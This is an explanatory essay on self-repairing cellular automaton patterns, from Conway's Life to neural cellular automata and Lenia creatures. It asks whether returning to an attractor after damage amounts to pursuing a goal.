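# Attractors and goals in self-repairing artificial life patterns

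## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly computes its next state from its own state and those of nearby cells. No part of the program steers the whole grid, yet lasting shapes form on it, and some recover from damage. In the well-known paper *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to act as the rule for every cell, so that a single starting cell would grow into a cartoon lizard. The online article includes a live copy of the pattern. A reader can erase part of the lizard with the mouse, and the missing part grows back.

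A self-repairing pattern returns to its form after damage, much as a ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Hardly anyone would call the bottom of the bowl the ball's goal, but researchers are more willing to use the word for self-repairing patterns. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) write that moving patterns in a cellular automaton called Lenia change course to achieve "what appears to be a more fundamental goal", namely keeping their shape.

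So what, if anything, does the lizard do that the ball does not? The same question applies to a salamander regrowing a leg, but nobody knows all the rules the leg's cells follow. With the lizard, anyone can download the rule, read every cell's value at every step, and inflict the same wound a thousand times. If returning to a state differs from aiming at it, the difference should be easier to find here than in an animal.

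### States, attractors and basins

The terms for describing a return come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed rule. A system's state space is the set of all its possible configurations, each represented by a point. If a ball can only move along a line and its speed can be ignored, one number describes its state, so its state space is a line. The state space of a picture on a grid has many more dimensions. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) used a close relative of the lizard, a green gecko on a grid of 40 by 40 cells with 16 numbers in each cell. A complete gecko is therefore a point in a space of 25,600 dimensions. As the system runs, the point moves along a path called a trajectory.

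An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. Kvalsund and Stovold distinguish four kinds:

- A fixed point is a single state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the ball at rest.
- A limit cycle is a loop of states that repeats after a fixed time. A pendulum clock has one: nudge the pendulum and it goes back to its usual swing.
- Quasi-periodic motion combines two or more rhythms that never come back into step, so it stays regular without ever exactly repeating.
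- A chaotic attractor holds trajectories within bounds while driving neighbouring ones apart, which makes long-range prediction hopeless.

A pattern that looks still on screen may not be at a fixed point, because its underlying values may be cycling by amounts too small to see.

The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which a system ends up in a given attractor. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry on the *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all surface water runs to the lowest point. Water that falls outside the basin's edge drains elsewhere. The strength of an attractor's pull doesn't determine the width of its basin. Kvalsund and Stovold point out that an attractor can reliably cancel every tiny disturbance and still be fragile, because its basin is small.

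A perturbation is a change from outside a system's ordinary dynamics that alters its state but not its rule. Pushing a ball in a bowl moves the ball without changing the bowl's shape, and erasing part of the lizard with a mouse sets some cells to zero without changing the neural network. The system then continues from its new state. Because the rule uses only present cell values, it can't treat a damaged lizard differently from a half-grown one with the same values. An observer calls part of the trajectory "repair" because they know what came before it.

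### A ball in syrup, a trough and a satellite

The simplest return can be worked out in full. Put the ball in a bowl of thick syrup, so that drag kills its momentum at once and only its position matters. Let *x* be its distance from the bottom in centimetres and *t* the time in seconds, and suppose that

dx/dt = −0.5x

The minus sign means the ball always moves towards the bottom, and the factor 0.5 sets how fast. At 10 cm it moves at 5 cm per second, and at 1 cm it moves at 0.5 cm per second. The solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−0.5t). A ball displaced by 10 cm is about 3.7 cm from the bottom after 2 seconds, 1.4 cm after 4 seconds and 0.5 cm after 6. If it starts at 20 cm, all these distances double, but it still approaches the bottom.

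The number −0.5 is an instance of something more general. Take two copies of a system whose states differ by a very small amount δ(0). Kvalsund and Stovold give the standard approximation for how the gap develops:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0)·e^(λt)

Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If it is negative, as with the ball, small perturbations die away. If it is positive, they grow, and the system is chaotic.

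An exponent of zero marks the case in between, where a displacement neither shrinks nor grows at any steady rate. In a level gutter instead of a bowl, a ball pushed up the side still rolls back to the bottom, but a ball pushed along the gutter stays where the push left it. The direction along the gutter is a neutral direction, and the attractor is now the whole line at the bottom. Lenia's moving patterns also have neutral directions, which Cool and colleagues call "free variables". A pattern knocked off course can recover its shape completely and travel on with a new heading. A system may therefore return in one respect and not in another, so a question about whether it comes back has to specify the respect.

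Many systems do not return to their earlier state after a disturbance. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives the example of a satellite. A small change in its speed or position puts it on a different orbit, and it has no tendency to resume the old one. (The same essay later offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. This is loose, because an orbit does not draw in neighbouring trajectories as a limit cycle, in the sense used here, does.) Flint also describes a table of moving billiard balls, where shifting one ball by a few inches will probably make them all come to rest in a quite different arrangement. Even the ball in the bowl settles back only because of friction. Without friction, it would swing from side to side for ever, rising as high as the last push had sent it.

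### Patterns on a grid

The mathematician John Conway devised the most famous cellular automaton, the Game of Life, which became widely known in 1970. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

Even this rule produces a kind of repair. The block is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell around the square has more than two, so the block does not change. If one of the four cells is deleted, the remaining three have two live neighbours each and survive, while the empty corner has exactly three and becomes live. The block is whole again after one step. If two cells are deleted, the remaining pair dies at once. Adding a single live cell against a side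 of the intact block also destroys it, leaving the grid empty four steps later. The block thus has a very small basin, and anyone can find parts of its edge using squared paper.

The glider is a pattern of five live cells that reproduces its own shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It does not return to its earlier course after being deflected. Cool and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Randall Beer classified the outcomes of all 2^24 (nearly 17 million) perturbations that a glider could receive from its surroundings. The outcomes included changes of form and direction. The most common eater, a hook-shaped pattern of seven cells, can absorb a glider that strikes it from the right angle. The collision deforms the eater, but it regains its original shape within a few steps.

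In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar pair these patterns with Flint's physical examples. They pair the glider with the satellite, the eater with a ball in a valley, and the block with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but never puts spilled water back. The bottle cap comparison slightly understates the block's ability to repair itself, since the block does replace a missing cell.

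Chan (2019), in *Lenia*, made the cellular automaton continuous by letting cell values range from 0 to 1, widening the neighbourhood to a disc, and having each step add a small amount of growth or decay. Chan found more than 400 "species" of self-maintaining pattern, called creatures here with no suggestion that they are alive.

Mordvintsev and colleagues chose a picture first and then trained a neural network to produce it, instead of choosing a rule and looking for patterns that survive under it. The network, which has about 8,000 parameters and is the same in every cell, is the rule of their neural cellular automaton.

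### Return, regulation and pursuit

Saying that the lizard "repairs itself" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can easily look like evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that after the perturbation the system returns to the attractor, or close enough that an observer sees the same shape. This claim is about where the system goes, so we can test it with just a stopwatch and a measure of distance. It is true of both the ball and the block with a missing corner.

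A stronger claim is that something in the system regulates the return. Klaus Krippendorff, in a definition on the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on the science of control, distinguishes a regulator, which detects discrepancies from some expectation and computes a correction, from a regulated part, which merely responds. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, make a similar distinction for living things. They use "dynamic stability" for cases where a tightly coupled network absorbs a disturbance collectively, and "regulation" only for second-order control, in which a distinct subsystem acts on the processes that build and maintain the organism.

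Watching a system return to a state cannot show whether regulation is present. A cart on a rail could have a sensor that measures its distance from a mark and a motor that drives it towards the mark at half that distance per second. Its position x, measured from the mark, would obey dx/dt = −0.5x, as the ball in syrup does, so the two graphs would look identical. But the cart has a part that measures and a part that gets moved, while the ball has only gravity and drag. Telling them apart requires opening the machine, or cutting the sensor's wire and seeing what happens.

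The strongest claim is that the system pursues the end state as a goal. A system can pursue an end state without returning to it, just as a person can search all afternoon for lost keys without finding them. There is no agreement on what pursuit does require. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) revisits two marks of a goal-directed process named by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The first is plasticity, which means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. The second is persistence, which means that the system stays on course despite disturbances by making internal adjustments to compensate. Nagel saw that a marble in a bowl might meet both criteria, so he added a further condition to exclude it, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure.

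Okasha also asks what kind of statement "its goal is such-and-such" is. It might describe a mental representation, which no one has proposed for the lizard. It might state an objective fact about how the system is organised, or it might express something that people project onto nature, perhaps usefully. Two observers could agree on every cell value in the lizard's recovery and still disagree about which kind of statement it is.

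### Two opposed answers

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", the attractor of a system that needs a continual flow of energy to keep going, as a flame or a living cell does. On this view, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and the other features people have used to define goal-directedness all follow from how such a system moves through its state space. The energy condition excludes the ball in the bowl. Cool and colleagues are inclined to drop this condition, partly because Lenia has no obvious counterpart of energy. They tentatively suggest that the shape of attractors and basins might be enough to place balls, Lenia creatures and human beings on a single scale of goal-directedness.

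On the opposing view, having an attractor is never enough for a system to have a goal. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) holds that self-organising processes, including those far from equilibrium, are not in themselves directed at anything. An end requires an individual that can act on its own behalf and a beneficiary, someone or something for whom reaching the end is good.

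## What happens when a neural cellular automaton repairs itself

Whether or not an attractor can ever amount to a goal, it helps to know what happens inside a pattern as it repairs itself. The lizard's update rule is short enough to describe in full.

### One step of the rule

Each cell in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* holds 16 numbers, known as channels. Three give the cell's red, green and blue. The fourth, alpha, gives its opacity and also marks it as living or empty. The other 12 are hidden channels, which never appear on screen. The designers gave them no meaning, so whatever work they do is a product of training. A single step goes as follows:

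1. For each channel, the program takes the cell's own value and estimates how steeply the values rise or fall across the surrounding 3 by 3 block, once from left to right and once from top to bottom. That makes 48 numbers, which the authors call the cell's perception.
2. The shared neural network, which has one middle layer of 128 units, turns these 48 numbers into 16.
3. The program adds the 16 outputs to the cell's channels. The outputs are changes, so an output of zero leaves the cell as it was.
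4. A random draw for each cell decides whether its change takes effect. The chance is one half in training, so about half the cells sit out any given step and the pattern can't depend on a shared clock.
5. Any cell with no alpha value above 0.1 in its 3 by 3 block counts as empty, and the program sets all its channels to zero.

No cell receives its coordinates or a view of the whole lizard, but each cell does compare nearby cells along two directions, and rotating those directions makes the lizard grow at an angle. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, calculate that a change can spread at most two cells per step. A wound in the tail therefore takes at least ten steps to affect a cell 20 places away.

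The fifth operation also makes the empty grid an attractor. Once every cell is empty, the grid stays empty. A reader who erases the whole lizard moves the system into the empty grid's basin, so nothing grows back.

### Growing, persisting and regenerating

Training starts from a seed, a single living cell in an empty grid. The program runs the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then compares the four visible channels with the target picture, pixel by pixel. The squared differences make up the loss. A standard algorithm works backwards through all the steps to find how each parameter contributed to the loss, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss. The rule does nothing at first, but after thousands of repetitions it grows a lizard from the seed.

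In their first experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues trained the rules to grow the picture from a seed, but did not constrain what happened afterwards. When they ran the trained rules past the training period, some patterns died out, some kept growing and a few happened to be nearly stable.

The second experiment aimed to make the picture an attractor, a state that the grid approaches and then stays in. Much longer training runs might have done this, but they would have needed a lot more memory, so the experiment used a pool of 1,024 grids, all of them seeds at first. In each round, the program draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst grid in the batch with a fresh seed, runs the rule, adjusts the parameters and puts the results back. Later runs therefore start mostly from grids that the rule has already produced. Early in training, these are malformed and half-finished lizards, and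 training adjusts the rule to bring them to the target too. Later, most of the pool consists of good lizards, and training adjusts the rule to keep them that way.

Training patterns to grow and stabilise also gave them some ability to repair themselves. Before training any pattern on damage, the authors let three persistent patterns develop for 100 steps, then removed one half or another, or cut a square from the centre. The three reacted quite differently, and the lizard regrew well. The authors think training to grow and stabilise had made self-destructive reactions unlikely, though nothing ruled out runaway growth or no response at all.

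The third experiment deliberately widened the basin of attraction. In each batch of eight grids, the program erased a random circle from the three best before running the rule. Patterns trained this way recovered far more reliably, even from rectangular cuts, which were not used in training.

These results came as animations of a few patterns. Zuo and colleagues repeated the three recipes under matched conditions with 30 automata, ten for each recipe, half of them growing a flower and half a heart. All 30 matched their picture closely at step 96. The team then ran them to step 4,096 and, separately, erased a circle from each finished pattern and measured its recovery over the next 80 steps. The recovery score is

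R = 100 × (E_damaged − E_final) / (E_damaged − E_before)

where each E is the error against the target picture. A full repair scores 100, no change scores 0, and a negative score means that the pattern got worse after the wound.

| Training | Error under 0.15 at step 4,096 | Error under 0.02 at step 4,096 | Mean recovery, flower | Mean recovery, heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow (seed only) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
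| Persist (pool) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −7% | +4% |
| Regenerate (pool and wounds) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +85% | +99% |

Zuo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15 for the long runs. This is very loose, since even an empty grid would pass, with a score of about 0.06 against the flower. At step 96, all 30 had passed a threshold of 0.02. If that threshold is applied to the individual results, none of the seed-only patterns remain on target.

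The lizard's ability to repair itself without training on damage was not typical, as the middle row of the table shows. On average, pool training left a wound about as bad after 80 steps as it had been at the start. Yet the pool-trained automata were the best at cancelling tiny disturbances. When Zuo and colleagues added faint noise to the finished patterns, these automata shrank it over 64 steps to roughly a fifth of its original size for the flower and an eighth for the heart. The damage-trained automata reduced it only to about 60% for the flower and let it grow slightly for the heart. A strong pull close to the attractor and a wide basin are therefore separate properties, and training on wounds produces the wide basin.

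Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) suggest in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* that any automaton trained to hold its form gets a basin of attraction, which damage training then widens. The recovery scores fit this if the original basin is often too small to include a pattern with a wound this size, or if recovery without damage training takes longer than 80 steps.

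### A still picture over moving values

Kvalsund and Stovold tested whether the fully grown green gecko is at a fixed point, as researchers had commonly assumed because it looks motionless. They trained it three times from different random starting parameters, with wounds included, and tracked all its values for thousands of steps. They switched off the random draw so that a given state always led to the same next state.

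This makes their geckos a little unusual. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, all 10 automata trained with the draw grew a good picture, but only 3 of 10 trained without it did, and six of the seven failures ended as empty grids. A lower learning rate fixed the problem in the few cases they retried. But the draw matters mainly for training, since all ten automata trained with it kept their pictures for 4,096 steps after the team turned it off.

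None of Kvalsund and Stovold's three geckos settled into a fixed state. The first looked complete by step 60, but its state kept drifting until about step 1,000 and then cycled around a loop about 0.016 units across, far too small to see.

Two measurements support this. The Lyapunov spectrum lists an exponent for each of many separate directions in the state space, starting with the largest. The Fourier spectrum breaks the motion down into its frequencies. The first gecko's largest exponent was zero, and its motion had one dominant frequency. Both results are expected for motion around a closed loop, where a push along the loop changes only the timing.

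The second and third geckos had four and three independent frequencies, which suggests quasi-periodic motion, and neither showed any sign of chaos. Their largest exponents were slightly negative, at −0.005 and −0.009, whereas quasi-periodic motion should give zeros. Kvalsund and Stovold attribute this to numerical error, because the motion showed no sign of dying away over 60,000 steps. The evidence that the motion persists is stronger than the evidence that it is quasi-periodic, because a rule that works in whole steps can also repeat a long cycle exactly with every exponent below zero.

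Kvalsund and Stovold then disturbed the first and third geckos. After faint noise, every run returned to the original attractor and resumed its oscillation. After large circular erasures of the kind used in training, the picture always recovered, but the underlying state did not always do so. Some runs of the first gecko ended in a second, larger loop centred 0.6 units from the original, while a run that did return ended 0.0009 units away. For the third gecko, the corresponding distances were 1.7 and 0.004. The third gecko's runs that ended in the secondary mode were within 0.004 of one another, which suggests one definite destination rather than a continuous range of possible ones. Kvalsund and Stovold lean towards treating this mode as a separate attractor, but they don't rule out a stable motion inside the original basin.

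If they are right, the damaged gecko was outside the basin of its original attractor. In that case, even the weakest claim about self-repair, that the system returns to its attractor, is false for these runs, although the repair looked perfect on screen.

### How far a wound reaches

Masumori and colleagues studied what the rest of the lizard does during repair. They trained eight lizards to recover from wounds, made by setting every channel to zero within five cells of a chosen point, and kept the random draw (usually with an 80% chance of updating). Most of the visible repair took place within about 45 steps, but the full state took hundreds of steps to return to the region it had left, judging by a two-dimensional map of its path, which may distort distances. Here too, the values had never stopped changing before the wound. They changed even with the random draw switched off, so the draw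 can't be the cause.

Most of this movement is tiny. To find out whether it matters, the team drew a circle around the wound and let all the cells inside it update normally. Outside the circle, they blocked any update with an average size of 0.01 or less. They then widened the circle from a radius of 5 cells to 20. Repair was significantly worse than in an unblocked lizard for radii up to 13. At 14, when the circle contained about 74% of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant.

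So cells far from the wound help to close it, though it is less clear what they contribute. Masumori and colleagues call the small movements fluctuations and argue that they help to coordinate the repair. But the block stops every small update outside the circle, including slow corrections. For example, it would have prevented a distant cell from making a necessary shift of 0.05 in ten equal steps. The 74% figure is only the point at which a test on eight lizards stopped detecting a difference, not a sharp boundary.

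The result may not carry over to other tasks either. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes automata that trace paths through mazes. Concentrating updates on the parts of the grid that were still active made their repair faster, both in steps and in individual cell updates.

A wound also changes the direction in which influence seems to run. Masumori and colleagues measured how much knowing one cell's present state improves a prediction of its neighbour's next state. In the intact lizard, this predictive influence ran outwards from a few fluctuating spots, mostly near edges and protruding parts. Just after a wound, it ran inwards in a ring around the hole and outwards beyond the ring. Some cells at middling distances deviated most from their usual values only after a delay, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those cells had become involved in the repair. They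 warn that the measure cannot prove causation, because neighbouring cells share much of their surroundings.

### A blue gecko that heals green

Some automata can return to more than one picture. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, studied an automaton trained to grow a gecko and switch its colour between green and blue whenever it receives a signal. They compressed each state of the whole grid to a point on a flat map and traced the point's path. After 2,000 rounds of training, the path ran from the seed to a green gecko, then to a blue one, and stopped there. By 4,000 rounds it had closed into a loop. A test on the uncompressed data confirmed that the compression had not created the loop. This automaton therefore has a green attractor and a blue one, and the signal switches it between them.

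At step 600, when the gecko was blue, the team set the cells in its middle to zero. The gecko grew back complete, but green, and stayed green until the run ended, which the team calls reaching the wrong attractor. The colour may depend on where the wound sends the state, because on the team's map the rule carries states in the upper part to green and states in the lower part to blue. The map's arrows are only a rough guide, because the team had to rebuild full grids from two-dimensional points to draw them, and the automaton may never pass through such grids on its own. When the team kept sending the colour signal after the wound, the state spiralled between the two attractors without quite reaching either.

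For the same gecko, if each cell's channels are treated as one point, the points form many small clusters instead of two attractors. A cell's neighbours determine which cluster it ends up in.

### Which variables count

The blue gecko reached its goal if that goal was to be a gecko, but not if it was to be a blue gecko. Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos raise the same problem in a way no viewer would notice. The loss compares only 4 of the 16 channels, so it constrains a quarter of the numbers in the grid and leaves the rest free. Countless different states therefore share the same correct picture. If only the picture counts, every wounded gecko got back to where it should be, but some did not if all the channels count.

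Kvalsund and Stovold do not say how much of the displacement of 0.6 units lies in the hidden channels. Even if all of it were in the visible channels, it could be too small to see. The pattern has about 500 living cells, and so about 2,000 visible numbers. If a straight-line distance of 0.6 were spread evenly over them, each number would change by 0.6/√2,000, or about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

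It is normal to judge recovery by only some of a system's variables. A heated room that cools and then returns to 20°C has recovered, even though its air molecules are all in new positions. Temperature is the relevant variable there because the thermostat senses temperature and not the positions of molecules. By contrast, no part of the gecko measures the picture. The network takes in all 16 channels in the same way, and the running system treats the four visible channels differently only in using alpha to mark cells as living. The visible channels matter because the loss uses them and because people can see them.

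There is also a case for counting the hidden channels when judging recovery, because they help determine what the pattern does next. Two geckos that look the same could therefore respond differently to another wound. The obvious test would be to wound a gecko already in the secondary mode, but Kvalsund and Stovold report no such test. Its displacement would matter as little as the rearranged air if it healed as well as before, but if it healed worse, its appearance would have been a poor measure of recovery.

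### Where the target is

A thermostat holds its target as a setting on a dial. The lizard's target is a picture that the training program reads. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) gives the usual arrangement formally, and it comes down to two lines:

Training: choose θ so that the visible part of X(T) is close to Y

Running: x(t+1) = x(t) + f_θ(x(t) and its neighbours)

Here Y is the target picture, θ is the network's parameters, X(T) is the whole grid at the end of a training run, x is a single cell, and f_θ is the network. Y appears only in the first line, so deleting the picture after training would not change how the lizard regrows.

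The trained parameters θ determine which picture grows, since one θ grows a lizard and another grows a flower. In that sense, training has put the picture into θ. But the shape of a bowl determines its lowest point in the same sense, without containing any record of where that point is. It would be a stronger claim to say that the rule, as it runs, compares the present state with a stored target and reduces the difference.

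The way these patterns grow counts against the stronger claim. In *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026) tracked the error against the target picture while 48 automata grew from seeds. The error fell steadily for the lizards. For a smiling face, with every cell updating at every step, it first rose above its starting value and then dropped sharply. That rise is weak evidence on its own, since someone walking round a wall also moves away from their destination for a while. The spider's web, grown under the same conditions, is stronger evidence because it came closest to its target at around steps 35 to 40, then settled slightly further away. A process that worked by reducing its distance from the picture would not have left a better match for a worse one, at least if it used the training loss as its measure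 of distance.

Bessonov, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory*, built a model that does store a record of its target. Every cell emits a signal that weakens with distance, and every cell stores the total it receives from all the others. Cutting away part of the tissue lowers the current totals, especially near the cut, and the gap between stored and current totals drives new growth. The model adds one cell at a time, where the gap drives growth most strongly, and never lets a total rise above its stored value. Growth stops when the totals match again. Bessonov and colleagues contrast this with models in which an amputation is a perturbation that decays. The lizard is a model of the second kind.

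The difference appears when the body is unusual. In Bessonov and colleagues' model, the cells had stored signals from their own body, so the same procedure restored rectangles, ellipses and letters, within limits of size and shape. The gecko's rule keeps no such record of the individual, and the gecko grew back green despite any traces of blue that survived the wound.

In *Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness*, Pio‐Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) evolved automata to form a smiley face on a 16 by 16 grid and scored them on only the first 35 steps. A successful automaton formed the face after about 20 steps and held it until step 35. When they let it run longer, the face deteriorated and lost features, even without noise. They interpret this as ageing caused by a loss of goal-directedness, because the cells have completed their task and have no new target.

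But the rule is the same at step 36 as at step 34, and no cell receives the step number as input. If the rule contained the goal of making a face at step 34, it still contained it two steps later. Only the scoring ended at step 35, and the 2020 lizards trained only to grow from a seed fell apart in much the same way. A defender could answer that goal-directedness belongs to the rule and the state together, so it can be present in one part of the state space and absent in another. That view is coherent, but it defines the goal by where trajectories lead, which attractors and basins already describe.

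A neural cellular automaton's grid can evidently carry something like a map of a pattern's parts, including missing ones. Pio‐Lopez and colleagues found that spatial information about the lost features remained in the tissue, and that targeted interventions could use it to restore them. Sato and colleagues found that by about step 32 the cells of a growing lizard pattern had sorted into groups matching its body, limbs, head and tail. Neither team identified any component that compares such a map with a complete version.

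If the running system has a target of its own, the best candidate is whatever it settles into, but then it can hardly ever miss. By step 4,096, eight of Zuo and colleagues' ten seed-only automata were far from their flower or heart. They had failed as measured by the loss, but they were still heading where their own dynamics led, and so was the gecko that turned green. Calling any of these outcomes a mistake requires a standard from outside the running rule. Here that standard is the trainer's picture, and whether a trainer's goal can also be the pattern's is a separate question.

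## What a Lenia creature keeps constant and what it lets change

The Lenia creatures that Chan found were not trained and have no target picture. They travel, and a creature that recovers its shape after a disturbance often leaves in a new direction. On screen this can look like an animal steering around danger or like a ball bouncing off a wall.

### The update rule

A step of Lenia takes each cell through four operations:

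1. The cell takes a weighted average, U, of the values around it. The set of weights, called the kernel, adds up to 1 and depends only on distance. For the Orbium, Lenia's best-known creature, the weights form a ring. They are zero at the cell itself, greatest halfway out and zero again at the edge of the neighbourhood.
2. A growth function, G, turns this average into a number between −1 and 1.
3. The program multiplies that number by a small time step, Δt, and adds the result to the cell's value.
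4. Clipping then keeps the value in range, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

Chan mostly used this growth function:

G(U) = 2·e^(−(U − μ)²/(2σ²)) − 1

Growth is fastest when the average equals μ, and σ sets how quickly growth falls off on either side. Chan's standard Orbium has μ = 0.15, σ = 0.016 and Δt = 0.1. A cell therefore grows only when the average around it is between about 0.131 and 0.169. In emptier or more crowded surroundings it shrinks by up to 0.1 per step. The Orbium moves because cells grow along its front and shrink along its rear.

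### One creature, many states

Every cell follows the same rule, so a creature copied to another part of the grid behaves exactly as before. The kernel depends only on distance, so rotating a creature doesn't change its behaviour either, apart from small errors caused by drawing a round shape with square cells. Chan turned an Orbium by 77 degrees and saw no difference. Rotating the lizard does change its behaviour, because its network compares neighbours along two fixed directions.

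An Orbium is a family of states, one for each position and heading, and the rule works the same way for all of them. It doesn't restore an Orbium's original heading after a disturbance, so an Orbium knocked one degree off course stays one degree off. After travelling 1,000 cells, it will be about 17 cells from where it would have been.

Cool and colleagues treat the whole family as the attractor, so they needed a measure that ignores position and heading to tell whether a creature had returned to it. They sort the creature's nonzero cell values from largest to smallest, compare the list with a reference list place by place, and take the mean difference. For example, a three-cell pattern with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.067 away from one with values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, wherever the cells are.

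The reference comes from 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed creature, started at 90 headings. The snapshot furthest from the reference sets the limit of normal variation. A disturbed creature counts as recovered when its average distance from the reference over five steps falls within that limit, and as dead when its values add up to less than 0.01. In the remaining runs, the creature either grows without bound (explosion) or turns into another pattern (metamorphosis).

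This measure ignores how the cells are arranged as well as where they are. Shuffling an Orbium's cells at random would leave its distance unchanged, although the shuffled pattern would presumably soon fall apart. Cool and colleagues accept that different patterns can get the same score, but report that the measure reliably separates the outcomes they care about.

Unlike the gecko's rule, Lenia's rule gives a reason to ignore some variables when judging recovery, since it treats all positions and headings alike.

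### The glider as a precedent

Beer's exhaustive study, *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), is the precedent for tests of this kind. "Cognitive domain", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, means the set of perturbations that a system can survive. It doesn't imply thinking.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, map how a glider reacts to perturbations. A glider has two basic forms, each with four orientations and two mirror images, for a total of 16 configurations. The perturbations it can survive fall into six classes, and the class and the glider's current configuration together determine its next configuration. Some of these changes put the glider on a different diagonal, but it can travel in only four directions, while an Orbium can travel in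 any direction.

A glider survives in few of its possible surroundings. Beer and colleagues considered a block of 78 cells, large enough to hold a glider and two layers of surrounding cells. About 144 quadrillion arrangements of the block have a glider in the middle, and the glider lasts another step in only one in every 786. This count treats all arrangements as equally likely, so about half of the surrounding cells are live in a typical case. A glider crossing a mostly empty grid is much more likely to survive.

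A full list is possible in Life only because each cell has two states. Lenia's cells take continuous values, so Cool and colleagues had to sample.

### Regions that yield no information

Cool and colleagues disturbed their creatures by hiding parts of the grid. No cell can read a value from an occluded region, so a cell near one averages only the cells it can still read:

U = (weighted sum of the visible cells) / (total weight of the visible cells)

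The division in effect fills the hidden part of each cell's neighbourhood with the average of the visible part. Without it, hidden cells would count as zeros, just as empty cells do, so hiding an empty region would change nothing until the creature entered it.

An occluded region disturbs a creature as soon as the kernels of its cells overlap the region, even if nothing is there. If 20% of a cell's kernel falls on an empty occluded region and the visible cells contribute 0.12, the average under the ordinary rule would be 0.12, and a cell of Chan's Orbium would shrink. With the region hidden, the average covers only the visible 80% of the kernel, so it rises to 0.12/0.8 = 0.15, and the cell grows as fast as it can. A cell in the same position whose ordinary average would be 0.15 gets about 0.19 and shrinks instead of growing.

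The team took four creatures from Chan's catalogue, the Orbium (labelled O2u), K4s, K6s and S1s. They built ten environments with occluded regions of different sizes, shapes and spacings. Each creature started at the centre of each environment, facing each of 360 directions, and ran for up to 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs.

The Orbium survived longest on average. It travels in a straight line until the kernels of its cells begin to overlap a region. If the region is ahead and to the right, the Orbium starts to rotate left, and rotates more strongly as it gets closer. It copes better with regions it meets at an angle than with those it meets head-on.

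K4s often follows the edge of a region and heads off in a new direction when the edge ends. In some head-on encounters, it collapses into a different, oscillating shape, then re-emerges travelling the opposite way. K6s also tends to follow edges, and it can survive heavy occlusion for a long time. S1s dies when it meets a region.

Cool and colleagues call the tendency to turn away from these regions "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. Nobody designed or selected the creatures for it. The name describes how the experimenters made the regions, but a creature's cells have no access to that. If the program gave each cell made-up values for the missing area that matched the average of its visible neighbours, every cell would compute the same number as before and the creature would take the same path. The cells respond to a changed average, whether missing or misleading information changed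 it.

### Large turns and the edge of the basin

To find out where the turning comes from, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent 3 by 3 occlusion at each point on a creature's body in turn. They recorded how long the creature took to recover, how distorted it became on the way and how far its heading changed.

In all four creatures, an occlusion on the right side generally caused a turn to the left, and one on the left caused a turn to the right. The points that caused the largest turns lay next to points where an occlusion destroyed the creature. But the layout differed:

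- The Orbium has a thin fatal zone at the centre of its front edge, extending into its core. Points that cause turns, some of nearly 180 degrees, lie ahead of the fatal zone.
- K4s has only scattered fatal points, also behind points that cause large turns. Neighbouring points can have very different effects, with one causing a gentle turn and the next a reversal.
- K6s has no fatal points at this scale, although occlusions at some points along its midline make it explode or change into another pattern. Its turns are comparatively weak.
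- S1s has fatal points along most of its front, so almost anything it runs into kills it before it can turn.

Large turns occurred only in recoveries that were slow and heavily distorted. Many other slow and distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn.

Cool and colleagues infer that large turns happen when a disturbance carries the creature close to the edge of its basin of attraction. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not locate the edge, which remains a hard computational problem. Slow recovery fits their account, just as a ball placed just inside the rounded rim of a bowl takes longer to start rolling back than one placed lower down. Their account also fits the finding that a small shift in the position of the occlusion can kill a creature that would otherwise have survived with a large change of heading.

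Part of the connection may have a simpler explanation. A creature has a front and a rear, so reversing it quickly means rebuilding each as the other, and it is bound to look distorted in between. It can turn gradually without this rebuilding. The Orbium turned gradually as it approached the larger regions, so some of its changes of course may never have taken it near the edge of its basin.

### Partial equifinality

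A system shows equifinality when it reaches the same end state from many different starting states. Lenia creatures show equifinality in their shape but not in their heading, which depends on how they were disturbed. Cool and colleagues call this combination partial equifinality and argue that it lets the creatures steer.

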